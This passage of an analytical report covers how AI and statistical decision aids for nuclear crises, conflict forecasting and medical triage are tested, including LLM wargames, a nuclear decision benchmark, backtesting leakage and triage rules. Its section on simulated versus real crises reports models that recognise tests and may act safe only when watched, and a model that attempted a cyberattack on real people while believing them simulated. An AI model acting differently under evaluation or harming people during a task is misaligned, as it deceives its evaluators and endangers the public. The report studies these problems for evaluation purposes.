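| Models choose from a list | Neither study tested this | Payne: tactical threshold reached in 20 of 21 games |

League and Dawson suggest that the escalation comes from the design of the game, especially the goal it sets. Their third version, which changed only Red's instructions, supports this. But they ran each version just a few times and acknowledge that they cannot rule out other explanations. They also do not name the model they used, so the choice of model may explain part of the contrast with Payne's results.

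Payne looks for the cause mainly in the models, because the rules alone cannot explain why the three behaved so differently under them. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to give more of the kind they prefer. On this view, the training raises the model's threshold for escalation but leaves it willing to escalate, and a deadline can push it past that threshold. Payne acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this.

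Panda and Reddie, whose essay on wargames League and Dawson were answering, attribute escalation to the models' training text, which contains a great deal about deterrence and coercion and comparatively little about how leaders defuse a crisis. A study by Touchent, cited by Jensen and colleagues, gives this some support. It found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when the prompt told them to reason in Japanese instead of English. Japanese writing about nuclear weapons may well differ from English writing, but changing the language can affect a model's answers in other ways. The restraint in League and Dawson's first two versions also shows that training text does not make escalation inevitable.

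These explanations are compatible. A model may have learned aggressive strategies from its training text, later training may suppress them, and a goal such as winning the dispute may bring them out again.

League and Dawson propose an experiment to find out how much the game contributes to nuclear use. Researchers would keep one model version and one scenario fixed and run all four combinations in the table. If nuclear use were common in all four, neither the goal nor the list could be the main cause. If it appeared only when the game set a goal, earlier studies would mostly have measured the effect of their own instructions. They estimate that the experiment would take a few hundred runs. With 100 runs per combination, it could reliably detect a difference of about 20 percentage points between two combinations, though only for that scenario.

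The experiment would not separate the effects of the model's later training from those of its training text, because a single model version combines both. Researchers could separate them by running the same game with a model before and after the later training. The training text would be the same in both cases, so any difference would come from the later training. League and Dawson also want to repeat the tests across many models, since running one model a thousand times only measures that model's bias more precisely.

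A commander who asks a decision aid for ways to defeat an adversary has set it a goal, much as League and Dawson did for Red. The aid might act calmly in a test where it chooses its own goals, but that result might reveal little about how it would answer the commander, so the test has to use the instructions, menus and background documents that the aid will have in service.

### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

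Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the data company Scale AI, used a large set of single decisions instead of long games. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, of which 76 concern how far to escalate in a crisis and 25 each concern arms control, stopping another state's nuclear programme, and whether to build nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which real country had to decide and added sentences to some versions to raise the pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, for about 380,000 answers.

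In the escalation scenarios, a model had to recommend one of five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The share of answers that chose either nuclear option, which Jensen and colleagues call the nuclear-option rate, ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for Zhipu's GLM, both from Chinese companies. Nearly all of these answers recommended only a threat. No model recommended using nuclear weapons in 2% or more of its answers, and Claude never did.

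A large part of the gap between this result and Payne's 95% comes from what each study counts. Payne's two-player games averaged about 16 turns, or about 31 decisions per game. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of being nuclear use, 47% of games would include nuclear use. The rest of the gap may come from Payne's rules, the accidents, or the way each side reacted to the other.

The same model often gave different answers to the same prompt. Across all models, the five answers were identical for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

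| Model | All five answers identical | Nuclear in some runs, non-nuclear in others |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE | 49% | 17% |
| Claude | 47% | 17% |
| GPT | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen | 37% | 27% |
| Llama | 36% | 20% |
| GLM | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek | 25% | 42% |

Jensen and colleagues ran the models at a temperature of 1, a setting that lets their wording and choices vary from run to run. A developer could lower the temperature to make an aid more consistent, but the answer it repeats might be wrong. The researchers also changed the order of the options each time. The reordering probably explains little of the disagreement, since the models chose each position in the escalation list between 17% and 23% of the time, close to the 20% expected if order made no difference.

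The nuclear-option rate varied widely with the country the model was advising. Averaged across the models, it was 31% for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States, in otherwise identical situations. The added sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate less, by at most eight percentage points, and the increase was statistically significant for only three models.

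Jensen and colleagues avoid calling the differences between countries a bias. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and in a sample the researchers reviewed, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. The differences could still make a forecasting aid misleading. If a US analyst uses a model to predict North Korea's actions, and the model predicts nuclear threats too readily, an ordinary crisis may look like a nuclear one.

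On nuclear questions, Claude was among the least forceful models in escalation but declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. A developer therefore cannot assume that a model's results in crisis tests apply to its advice on treaties.

### Tendencies and correct answers

Jensen and colleagues gave the benchmark no reference answers because they expected experts to disagree, and they did not collect human answers for comparison. The benchmark therefore measures what models tend to recommend, and a low nuclear-option rate does not show that the advice is good. An aid that always recommended no escalation, even when an ally was under attack, would have a rate of 0% and be perfectly consistent. Two aids could also each recommend nuclear threats in 15% of cases without any of those cases being the same.

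The disagreement between runs can still be used to calculate a minimum error rate. All five answers agreed on 43% of the escalation prompts and at least four agreed on 67%, so exactly four agreed on 24% and at most three on the other 33%. If each prompt has exactly one correct option, at least one of the five answers was wrong on the 24% and at least two were wrong on the 33%, so at least 18% of all answers were wrong.

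The true share could be far higher, since a model can give the same wrong answer five times. It could also be lower if some prompts have two equally good options. Switching between those options would not be an error, but a commander who asked only once would get one of them by chance and not know that the model might have recommended the other.

The fixed list of options also shapes the results. Jensen and colleagues reran a sample of prompts with "None of the above" as an extra choice. Models chose it in 19% of escalation answers and 39% of the others, most often in arms control, where the only original options were to cooperate or not. All 14 arms control answers that rejected both options proposed conditional cooperation. The two-option version had turned some of these qualified answers into refusals, so high refusal rates, such as GLM's 72%, probably overstate the models' opposition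 to arms control.

The escalation results may have been affected most by the options missing from the list, which included asking for more information, consulting allies and sending the adversary a private message. An aid could not have recommended checking the sensors, as officers did in 1979 and 1980. Free-form answers would solve this but are harder to score. The two scenario writers independently tried to match the models' 40 alternative proposals to the original options. At least one writer matched 28 of the proposals to the model's usual answer, but both did so for only 20.

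### From a simulated crisis to a real one

A model may also behave differently in a simulation because it recognises that it is being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, so testers may find it harder to tell when this happens. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that recognising a test influenced a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts from Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour. In a simulated crisis, a model might hold back in order to look safe, or use nuclear weapons freely because nobody can die. A model can also mistake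 reality for a test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Mythos 5 tried to carry out a cyberattack on real people during an AISI security test in July 2026, and that in replications it frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks it is in a simulation. Restraint deserves less weight, especially in a scenario as visibly artificial as Payne's State Alpha and State Beta, because it may disappear when the model believes the crisis is real.

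The specific rates also go out of date quickly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models than those tested by Payne and by Jensen and colleagues, and Claude Sonnet 4 was already nine months old when Payne's paper appeared. The general patterns may last longer. Payne sees strong similarities between the three models' styles and how an earlier generation played simpler strategy games. But nobody has shown that GPT-5.2's reversal under deadlines occurs in its successors, and the Pentagon's policy of adopting new models within 30 days leaves little time to check. League and Dawson suggest keeping local copies of models so that a vendor cannot change them during a study, but note that commanders may be using newer versions.

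Payne's tournament also came close to testing one of the failures from earlier warning systems. In one scenario, intelligence agencies report with high confidence that the opponent is about to launch a massive nuclear strike. In a game against Gemini, Claude began by returning its forces to their original positions, because another part of its briefing described significant gaps in the intelligence on the opponent. Claude eventually won. In another game with the same scenario, Gemini launched an all-out nuclear attack on turn 4, the only time any model deliberately chose one.

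A developer could turn this into a proper test of a warning aid by giving the aid a launch report with sensor data that either confirmed or contradicted it, then counting how often the aid flagged the contradiction and how often it classified a real attack as a false alarm. If the aid received the raw sensor data, the test would cover the false data of 1979 and 1980 and the reflections that caused the Soviet satellites' false alarm. The tester could also leave an input missing, as one was in the Fukushima accident, and check whether the aid reported that it could not estimate the dose. Comparing the aid's statements with the documents it received would reveal invented claims like the one about the Chinese ship's cargo.

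A simulated crisis played by AI models could not show how a crew would read the Vincennes displays or whether Patriot's operators would question a classification, because no people take part. It would also miss an outdated record, like the one for the school in Minab, unless the designer had put a newer, contradictory record in the aid's files.

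## Replaying past crises

The simulated crises played by AI models had no correct ending, because their designers had invented them. Real crises do have a recorded ending. In a historical replay, a tester gives the aid only what people knew at some past moment and compares its answer with what happened. Forecasters call this backtesting. It takes five steps:

1. Choose a moment and a question that someone had to answer then.
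2. Reconstruct the information available at that moment, including its gaps and errors.
3. Remove everything that came later, from the file and from the aid itself.
4. Obtain the aid's answer several times, in the form it would use in service.
5. Score the answers against the record, using a rule chosen in advance.

### A worked example from 1984

The Soviet false alarm of September 1983 is an obvious candidate for replay, but the record is mostly retired officers' recollections and is not detailed enough to show exactly what the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, saw.

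A few months later, US analysts faced a better-documented question, whether Soviet leaders really feared a surprise US nuclear attack or were spreading propaganda. The leaders had been warning that such an attack was possible, and in November 1983, during a NATO exercise called Able Archer, they put air forces in Germany and Poland on heightened alert. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, reviewed how US intelligence had answered the question. The government has since declassified part of the report, which was originally secret.

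The tester might choose May 1984, when the intelligence agencies wrote a special estimate. By then the agencies knew that the KGB's head of foreign intelligence had told subordinates to help prevent a US surprise attack. They also knew that Soviet and Czechoslovak spies had orders to look for US war preparations, and that Soviet missile submarines had moved to shorter readiness times.

For other information, it is harder to decide whether and when the aid should receive it. The FBI had noticed that, from 1982, Soviet agents were seeking more US military plans, but this never reached the analysts. Including it would give the aid more than the analysts had, but leaving it out would repeat a failure to share information that a real aid, with access to FBI files, might have avoided. The tester would also have to work out from a partly redacted text when Washington received each report from Oleg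 Gordievsky, a KGB officer who later defected to Britain.

The 1984 estimate stated firmly that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict. The Board concluded in 1990 that at least some of them had genuinely feared it. That conclusion can serve as a reference answer, but the Board admitted that part of its confidence came from later information. The National Security Archive (2018) describes a shortage of primary Soviet sources beyond Gordievsky's material, although the documents it published support his account of the KGB's search for signs of an attack. Historians still disagree about whether US and NATO actions justified the fear, according to the Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War*.

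Suppose the aid gives a 30% chance that the fear is real. The Brier score, a common measure for such forecasts, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the fear was real, 0 if not), so lower is better. If the fear was real, the aid scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49, which is worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast always gets. Yet 30% may have been a sensible reading of the evidence. The Board itself thought that an analyst in 1984 could reasonably have considered propaganda or a Kremlin power struggle more likely.

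The Board's main complaint was that analysts had used the estimate to defend one interpretation. It wanted them to give each interpretation a probability and to assess the danger of wrongly rejecting it. An aid that returned "30%, but very dangerous to ignore" would have helped the president more than the actual estimate did, but a Brier score would evaluate only the 30%, not the warning.

### Leakage

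Text from today's internet includes accounts of how the Cuban missile crisis and Able Archer ended, so a language model trained on it may reproduce those outcomes even if later documents are removed from the test file. This is one form of leakage, the presence of later information in the training data or the test input.

League and Dawson ran into the problem in a set of Napoleonic wargames. The model playing France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever the state of the game. They connect this to a finding by scholars at MIT and Boston University that language models do worse when a task departs from its familiar version, because they are partly reciting. League and Dawson don't name the model or say how many games they ran, so this is an anecdote. Still, it shows how badly a replay can mislead, since the same model would have got full marks if asked in a faithful replay what Napoleon would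 do in 1812.

Testers usually look for leakage by comparing a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training text ends. If it scores much higher on the earlier events, they suspect that it memorised the answers. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that this check is unreliable. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models on questions settled at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still scored higher on the older questions, because models have more information about the period near their cutoff and that information becomes outdated. Equal scores before and after the cutoff don't rule out leakage either. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone, however many a tester collects, cannot distinguish memorisation from skill and this recency effect.

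A faint memory of a past crisis is enough to distort a model's score. Suppose a forecaster who didn't know the outcome would have given an event a 20% chance, and the event happened. That forecast has a Brier score of 0.64. A model that moves halfway from that forecast to the remembered outcome gives 60% and scores 0.16. In general, moving a fraction w of the way reduces the Brier score by a fraction w(2 − w), so moving halfway reduces it by three quarters. The gain is largest for surprising events that the training text covered well, and famous crises tend to be both surprising and well covered.

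To measure the effect, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of an open model on nearly identical news-style documents about forecasting questions. The first copy's documents stated the outcomes, and the second copy's left them out. One document per question improved the first copy's Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 documents per question improved it by 0.063. With 64 documents, the gain was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The internet surely holds far more than 64 documents about the Cuban missile crisis, so a model's score on a replay of that crisis may partly reflect knowledge of the outcome.

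Zhang and Stadie found a clear sign of leakage in only one commercial model, GPT-5.5. Its advantage over forecasts that older models in its family had made in real time fell by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff. They found no significant effect in other leading models, but their tests could easily have missed effects smaller than about 0.05. These methods need either questions from both sides of the cutoff or a comparable model that has not seen the answers, and a tester has neither for a crisis in 1962 or 1983.

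The test file can also leak the outcome. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a date-restricted search that still returned an article on how the Electoral College works, which was relevant to the query only because of the events of 6 January 2021. Questions written from later news are also suspect, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. A 1984 file built from the Board's report would have the same problem, because the Board used hindsight to pick out revealing facts that the analysts had received among a mass of other reports.

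### Remedies for leakage

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to ignore everything after a certain date. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), this fails because models cannot reliably date what they learned in training. The paper proposes a system called TimeSPEC, which splits the model's reasoning into separate claims, checks the date of each, and lets only verified claims into the final forecast. This should catch direct recall of later events, but it may miss cases where training on the outcome leads the model to select older facts that point to it.

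Testers can also disguise the case by changing the names, dates and places, as researchers have done with financial forecasts. In Zhang and Stadie's terms, rewriting a question lowers w. But they also cite a study in which questions that a language model had written or rewritten showed no drop in scores after the cutoff, even though the models had been exposed to the material. A disguised case can therefore show no sign of leakage when leakage is still present. A good disguise is also hard to make. Most models would probably recognise the Cuban missile crisis from a description of a superpower finding a rival's missiles on a nearby island. A tester who changes enough to prevent this may remove facts the aid needs, such as who the Soviet leaders of 1984 were when the aid has to judge whether they were afraid.

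League and Dawson propose that a tester start with the exact history and change more and more of it until the model stops repeating what happened. In the 1812 game, the tester might first suppose that Russia kept to Napoleon's trade embargo against Britain, and then also that France had lost half its army. If the model still invades, it is reciting what it knows of the history. League and Dawson expect a model to recite less when it is given detailed information about the game. The method can show whether an aid responds to the facts it is given, but once the tester has changed those facts, the tester can no longer look up the right answer in the historical record.

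Researchers have also trained models only on text from before a certain date. The training text cannot include the outcome of a later crisis, so testing such a model on that crisis may show whether a forecasting approach works. The results don't establish how well the deployed aid works, because it runs on a different model trained on far more data.

Forecasting future events avoids leakage altogether, because nobody, including the aid's developer, knows the outcome when the aid records its answer. The developer must then wait for events to happen, and might collect hundreds of these forecasts a year about military exercises, border clashes and ship movements, but perhaps none about a nuclear crisis. The results would then support relying on the aid's judgement of ordinary tension, but relying on it in a nuclear alert would need separate justification.

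### One branch of history

Even if an aid had no memory of how a crisis ended, a replay would show only the result of the decision that people actually made. During Able Archer, the US officers in charge saw evidence of the Soviet alert and did nothing, and the danger passed. The Board thought they had acted correctly, though out of instinct. If an aid recommended raising the US alert level in the same situation, a tester could see that it disagreed with the officers, but not what would have happened if they had followed its advice. Replay is therefore better suited to testing forecasts than recommendations.

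There are also few crises to replay. If an aid handled 20 of them without a mistake, the rule for clean demands would put its failure rate below 14%, but only if those 20 resembled the next one. Such a small set can easily lose its value as a test, because each time developers adjust the aid after a poor result and rerun the same crises, the score becomes a less reliable guide to how the aid would perform in a new one.

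No replayed crisis ended in nuclear war, and if one had, the archives used for replay might not have survived. An aid that always predicted restraint would therefore have a perfect record of predicting whether nuclear war occurred, and reckless advice could look wise because war happened not to follow. If each of ten serious crises had carried a 10% risk of nuclear war, the chance of surviving all ten would still have been 35%, so the historical record is compatible with crises being either that dangerous or nearly harmless.

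### ICEWS and ViEWS

Civil wars happen often enough to allow a fairer test of models fitted to history. The US government's Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS) began at DARPA in 2007. According to slides from Parus Analytics, it had $40 million in funding for 2007–2011 and aimed to forecast instability in Asia 6 to 24 months ahead with 70% to 80% accuracy.

In *Learning from the Past and Stepping into the Future*, Ward, Metternich and colleagues (2013) built a civil-war model with funding from the project. The model used news reports of protests, threats and fighting, and data on each country's political system, poverty and excluded groups. They fitted it to one set of months and tested it on later ones, up to December 2011. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.99 for ranking months by risk in the fitted data and 0.98 in the new data. In the new data,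 it flagged 199 of the 286 country-months with conflict and raised false alarms in 33 of the 1,781 peaceful ones.

Four of those conflicts were new. In the month each began, the model gave Senegal a probability of 26%, Nigeria 11%, Libya 0.044% and Syria 0.037%. All were well below the 50% threshold for a flag, so in all 199 months that the model flagged correctly, a conflict was already under way. This is not apparent from the 0.98. Forecasting peace everywhere would have been right in 86% of the months, which is higher than the accuracy ICEWS was aiming for in Asia, but it would not have warned of any conflict.

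Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the model did worse in this period than expected from its statistics. They chose not to compare it with a simple forecast that conflict continues where it already exists, arguing that such a forecast explains nothing. Users who want warnings need that comparison. Ward and colleagues also warn of "second-order overfitting", in which researchers keep adjusting a model until it does well on one test set.

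An influential model of civil war did much worse when used to forecast. James Fearon and David Laitin published it in 2003, using data up to 1999. At a threshold of 10%, the model caught 15 of the 40 conflicts that began in 2000–2009 and raised 245 false alarms. Several of its variables were statistically significant, which shows that a model can explain past wars well and still be of little use in predicting the next one.

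ICEWS also had a live success. According to AFCEA's *Data Analytics Programs Help Predict Global Unrest*, analysts forecast a possible political crisis in Paraguay three months before its parliament removed the president in June 2012. It is impossible to judge how impressive that is without knowing how many other warnings were false alarms. Predictive Heuristics' *Prediction versus Explanation?* (2013) reports that ICEWS was also criticized for missing the Arab Spring, at a time when it covered only Asia.

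ViEWS, a forecasting project of Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), runs competitions that score models on both past and live periods, which makes the two sets of scores easier to compare. In the first competition, entrants forecast changes in deaths from conflict in Africa for 2017–2019, which had already passed, and for October 2020 to March 2021, which was still in the future. *The Results of a Prediction Competition* (Vesco, Colaresi and Hegre, 2022) reports that models could beat a baseline on the live period, and that combining all the entries did better than the average entry. But even sophisticated models, which handled continuing conflicts well, failed to anticipate when violence would rise, fall or spread. On one measure that rewards predicting the right direction, a forecast of no change beat every country-level entry for October 2020.

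In the second competition, Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2025), in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, forecast the full range of possible death tolls for small areas of Africa and the Middle East. They took the sound precaution of setting up their models using only data up to October 2017. On data from 2018 to 2023, the models beat benchmarks based on past violence on almost every measure. The live test began in July 2024, and PRIO reported that by February 2025 the leader at both country and local level was Conflictology, a benchmark that forecasts from the death counts of the previous 12 months. Mittermaier's team was among the closest challengers at local level.

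That ranking was interim, and a few wars can decide the result over such a short period. Even so, a developer who had only the replay would have concluded that the complex models were better. Any replay of a crisis aid needs an equally simple baseline, such as a rule that the adversary will do what it did last time.

### VRYAN

The Soviet leaders' fears in the early 1980s drew partly on VRYAN, a computer model that the KGB developed in the 1970s. Its name was a Russian acronym for surprise nuclear missile attack. (The KGB also ran an operation called RYaN, in which agents looked for direct signs of an attack.) According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, VRYAN combined 40,000 weighted elements into a measure of Soviet power relative to that of the United States, which was set at 100. The elements reportedly reflected the military, political and economic factors that Soviet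 analysts thought had been decisive in World War II.

The KGB considered the Soviet Union safe at 60 and wanted a margin of 70. If the figure fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leadership that they could not guarantee Soviet security. By 1984 the figure was 45.

VRYAN may have measured the balance of power quite well. US simulations that approximated it suggested that after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed for their wartime objectives. Its weak point was the assumption that a decisive US lead might tempt Washington to attack. No country had ever launched a nuclear attack on a nuclear-armed rival, so there was no case from which to derive a threshold of 40 or any other number. The model might have scored excellently on a replay of the German surprise attack of 1941, because its builders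 had that war in mind. The absence of a US attack could not reveal an error in the model either, because it predicted no attack at a figure of 45.

It is unclear how much VRYAN influenced decisions. The Politburo received monthly reports, but the Board found no sign that the model was tied to military plans. A partly blacked-out passage mentions a Soviet first strike within weeks of the figure falling below 40. The Board suspected that leaders, nearly all of whom had trained as engineers, took the numbers seriously.

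### Replaying recorded data

Replay is more useful for testing aids that check sensors, because they read measurements instead of history. A program trained only on radar tracks cannot have learned how a crisis ended, and a military can store millions of tracks for replay. Running recordings of coalition patrols over Iraq before 2003 through Patriot's software might have shown how often it mistook a returning jet for an anti-radiation missile. The false messages of June 1980 and the moon echoes of 1960 would make good permanent tests for any new warning aid.

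Target databases can be tested in a similar way. A tester could take the entries as they stood five years ago, compare them with what later inspection found at each site, and count how many were already out of date. This check could have revealed the kind of error behind the Minab strike without anyone having to suspect a mistake in that school's entry.

The recordings must keep their original gaps and errors. If an engineer fills the gaps in a nuclear plant's instrument data before replaying an accident, the test won't show how the aid handles the kind of missing data that disabled SPEEDI. Recordings can also reproduce only conditions that sensors have already captured. The Soviet satellite system that misidentified sunlight as missiles in 1983 was new, so there was little past data to replay.

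## Replaying patient records for triage

Past crises are few, but developers of a triage aid can test it on the hospital records of hundreds of thousands of injured patients. They give the aid only what a medic could have known in the first minutes and compare its answer with the patient's later treatment or survival. Most of these patients, though, arrived one at a time at hospitals whose staff could give each of them full attention.

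### A triage rule and its errors

A new triage aid has to improve on the simple rules that medics already use. The best known in the United States is START, short for Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment. Kahn, Schultz and Miller (2009), in *Does START triage work?*, trace it to Orange County, California, in the 1980s and call it the de facto national standard. A medic needs no equipment and follows these steps:

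1. Tag anyone who can walk green, for minor injuries.
2. If a casualty isn't breathing, open the airway. Tag the casualty red (immediate) if breathing starts and black (dead or beyond saving) if it doesn't.
3. Tag anyone who takes more than 30 breaths a minute red.
4. Tag anyone without a pulse at the wrist red.
5. Tag anyone who can't follow a simple command red.
6. Tag everyone else yellow, for care that can wait.

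Suppose medics apply such a rule to 100 casualties, of whom 20 need immediate care:

| | Needs immediate care | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged red | 15 | 16 | 31 |
| Tagged another colour | 5 | 64 | 69 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of people needing immediate care whom the rule identifies, here 15 of 20, or 75%. Specificity is the share of the others whom it does not tag red, here 64 of 80, or 80%. The five missed casualties are the undertriage, and the 16 unnecessary red tags are the overtriage. Studies divide these counts by different totals, so two studies can report very different rates for the same performance. The overtriage here is 16% of all casualties, 20% of those who could have waited and 52% of the red tags.

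The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well a rule ranks people. It is the chance that a randomly chosen casualty who needs immediate care gets a more urgent rank than a randomly chosen one who doesn't, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. In the example, the rule puts 60% of such pairs in the right order and ties on 35%, which gives an AUC of 0.775. The AUC doesn't distinguish between overtriage and undertriage.

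### A train crash in California

Researchers have rarely checked START against the outcomes of victims in a real disaster. Kahn and colleagues did so for a head-on collision between a commuter train and a freight train in Placentia, California. They date the crash to 2003 in their abstract, but it happened on 23 April 2002, according to the NTSB's *Collision of Burlington Northern Santa Fe Freight Train with Metrolink Passenger Train* (2003).

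Kahn and colleagues reviewed the hospital records of 148 victims, using definitions of each colour that they had set in advance. A patient was truly red if doctors had to perform one of several urgent interventions within six hours, such as a blood transfusion, help with breathing or a major operation. A patient who needed none of these but stayed in hospital for at least 24 hours was truly yellow, and the rest were truly green.

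| Tag at the scene | Truly red | Truly yellow | Truly green | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 | 14 | 6 | 22 |
| Yellow | 0 | 9 | 59 | 68 |
| Green | 0 | 3 | 55 | 58 |
| Total | 2 | 26 | 120 | 148 |

The tags were right for 66 patients, or 45%. Medics overtriaged 79 patients and undertriaged three, none of whom needed resource-intensive treatment. Tagging everyone green would have been right for 81% of patients, but it would have missed both patients in immediate danger.

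START's sensitivity for red patients was 100%, but there were only two such patients, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 16% to 100%. Both died, one on arrival at hospital and the other about six weeks later, so the crash doesn't show that a correct red tag saved anyone. The tags did affect the order of transport, with red-tagged patients reaching hospital after a median of 1.3 hours and the others after about 2.3 hours.

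It is unclear how much of the overtriage came from the rule and how much from the people applying it. According to the records, seven patients whom medics tagged yellow or red were walking at the scene. Medics also seem to have treated people strapped to backboards as unable to walk. These errors occurred under unusually good conditions, because a county-wide disaster drill was due to start an hour later within two miles of the crash, and many of the responders were already there.

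Triage looks more accurate in drills. In one series of exercises, responders tagged 84% of 1,090 simulated casualties correctly, according to *Factors affecting the accuracy of prehospital triage application and prehospital scene time*. A drill can measure whether medics followed the rule, whereas Kahn and colleagues compared the tags with what the patients turned out to need. A medic who follows START perfectly can still give top priority to a healthy person who is breathing fast from fear.

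*Comparison between simple triage and rapid treatment and Taiwan Triage and Acuity* also covers real disaster victims, but researchers applied START afterwards, to the records of 105 people who came to one emergency department after an earthquake. They measured how well it predicted who could go home. START and the hospital's usual scale both had an AUC of 0.709, but START had 82% sensitivity and 55% specificity, compared with 91% and 45% for the usual scale. Two aids with the same AUC can therefore make a different mix of errors.

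### Comparisons on trauma registries

Trauma registries, which collect standard data on injured patients from many hospitals, provide enough records to compare triage rules on large samples. Suda, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Management of mass casualty incidents*, reviewed such comparisons for a German treatment guideline. The largest comparison applied several rules to the records of 530,695 patients and measured how well each predicted death. START and two similar rules, CareFlight and the New York fire department's, all had an AUC of about 0.85. The Sacco method, which calculates a score instead of following a few yes-or-no steps, reached 0.88.

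The results depend on which patients are in the records. On a different set of 195,709 records, START had an AUC of 0.80 for people aged 16 to 64. The military rule Battlefield Casualty Drills had an AUC of 0.73 for that age group but 0.62 for people aged 65 and over. When researchers changed START to tag everyone over 75 yellow instead of green, its AUC on the largest dataset rose from 0.846 to 0.858.

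Children were harder to sort. In records of 31,093 injured children, START identified 54% of the 1,572 who belonged in the red category and gave the rest a less urgent tag. Its specificity was 85%. Together, these figures imply that only about one red tag in six was right. The other two rules in that comparison did no better overall, since the one with higher sensitivity had lower specificity.

In two smaller studies, START erred toward undertriage, whereas in the train crash it erred toward overtriage. One study applied START to the charts of 100 emergency patients and found 12% overtriage and 33% undertriage, according to *Accuracy of Triage Systems in Disasters and Mass Casualty Incidents*, compared with 53% and 2% in the crash. In *Comparison of START triage categories to emergency department triage* (2015), START gave red or yellow tags to only 33% of the 21 patients who needed emergency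 treatment. A standard five-level hospital scale placed 95% of them in its top three levels, though counting three of the five levels makes a high percentage easier to reach.

Part of the difference probably arises because researchers reading charts follow START exactly, while medics at a crash may choose a more urgent tag when in doubt. The patients and the definitions of "immediate" also differed. A developer who quoted only one of these studies could therefore make START look either far too cautious or dangerously lax.

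Suda and colleagues conclude that no triage rule can be scientifically proven superior in every respect. They also note that the big registry comparisons didn't involve mass-casualty incidents. A sample of half a million gives a tiny margin of error for the kind of patient in the registry, but it can't be used to tell how closely that patient resembles someone who has lain under rubble for three hours while 200 others wait for the same ambulances.

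### Moving a score to new patients

The COVID-19 pandemic showed the risk of applying a score from one group of patients to another. In 2020 hospitals feared running out of ventilators, and many US states had rules for rationing them. Most of these rules relied on the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which gives each of six organ systems up to four points according to how badly it is failing. New York's guidelines, written in 2015 for an influenza pandemic, gave the lowest priority to patients who scored above 11.

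Doctors designed SOFA in the 1990s to describe how sick intensive-care patients were, and it turned out to predict death reasonably well. In 2016, Seymour and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.74 among US intensive-care patients with suspected infections. But in 2021, Raschke and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.59 among 675 patients with COVID-19 pneumonia who had gone on ventilators. Age alone predicted death better, with an AUC of 0.66. If a hospital had used SOFA to choose between two such patients, it would have picked the likelier survivor only slightly more often than a coin toss would.

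A probable reason is that these patients were alike in most of what SOFA measures. A score that separates someone with failing kidneys, liver and heart from someone with a mild infection may help little when everyone in the queue has similar lung failure. A triage aid could have the same problem after a building collapse, when most casualties may have crush injuries. It might have achieved a high AUC on a registry through easy comparisons, such as between broken wrists and gunshot wounds, but would then have to rank 50 people with similar injuries.

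Researchers also tested whether SOFA's errors fell equally on different groups. Ashana and colleagues examined 113,158 Black and white patients with sepsis or acute respiratory failure at 27 US hospitals, and reported in 2021 that SOFA overestimated deaths among Black patients and underestimated them among white patients. In a simulation of a common rationing rule, these errors wrongly kept 9.4% of all Black patients out of the highest priority group. Removing creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, from the score reduced the disparity. Creatinine can be high because of long-standing kidney disease, which is more common among Black Americans and does not necessarily mean that a patient is about to die. A single AUC for all patients would not have revealed the problem, so testers need to compare predicted and actual deaths within each group.

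Even an accurate forecast of death might be the wrong basis for rationing. Suppose one patient has a 50% chance of surviving with a ventilator and no chance without it, while another has a 90% chance with it and 70% without. A rule that favours the likelier survivor gives the ventilator to the second patient, raising that patient's chance of survival by 20 percentage points, whereas giving it to the first would raise theirs by 50. All of Raschke's patients received ventilators, so their records can't show how they would have done without one.

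An aid can also fail on ordinary patients when it moves to another hospital. External validation tests it on patients from somewhere its developers didn't use. The best-known example is a test of a sepsis warning model made by Epic, the US medical-records company, and installed in hundreds of hospitals. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021, Wong and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model gave alerts on 18% of the stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, and only 12% of the alerts were for patients who had it.

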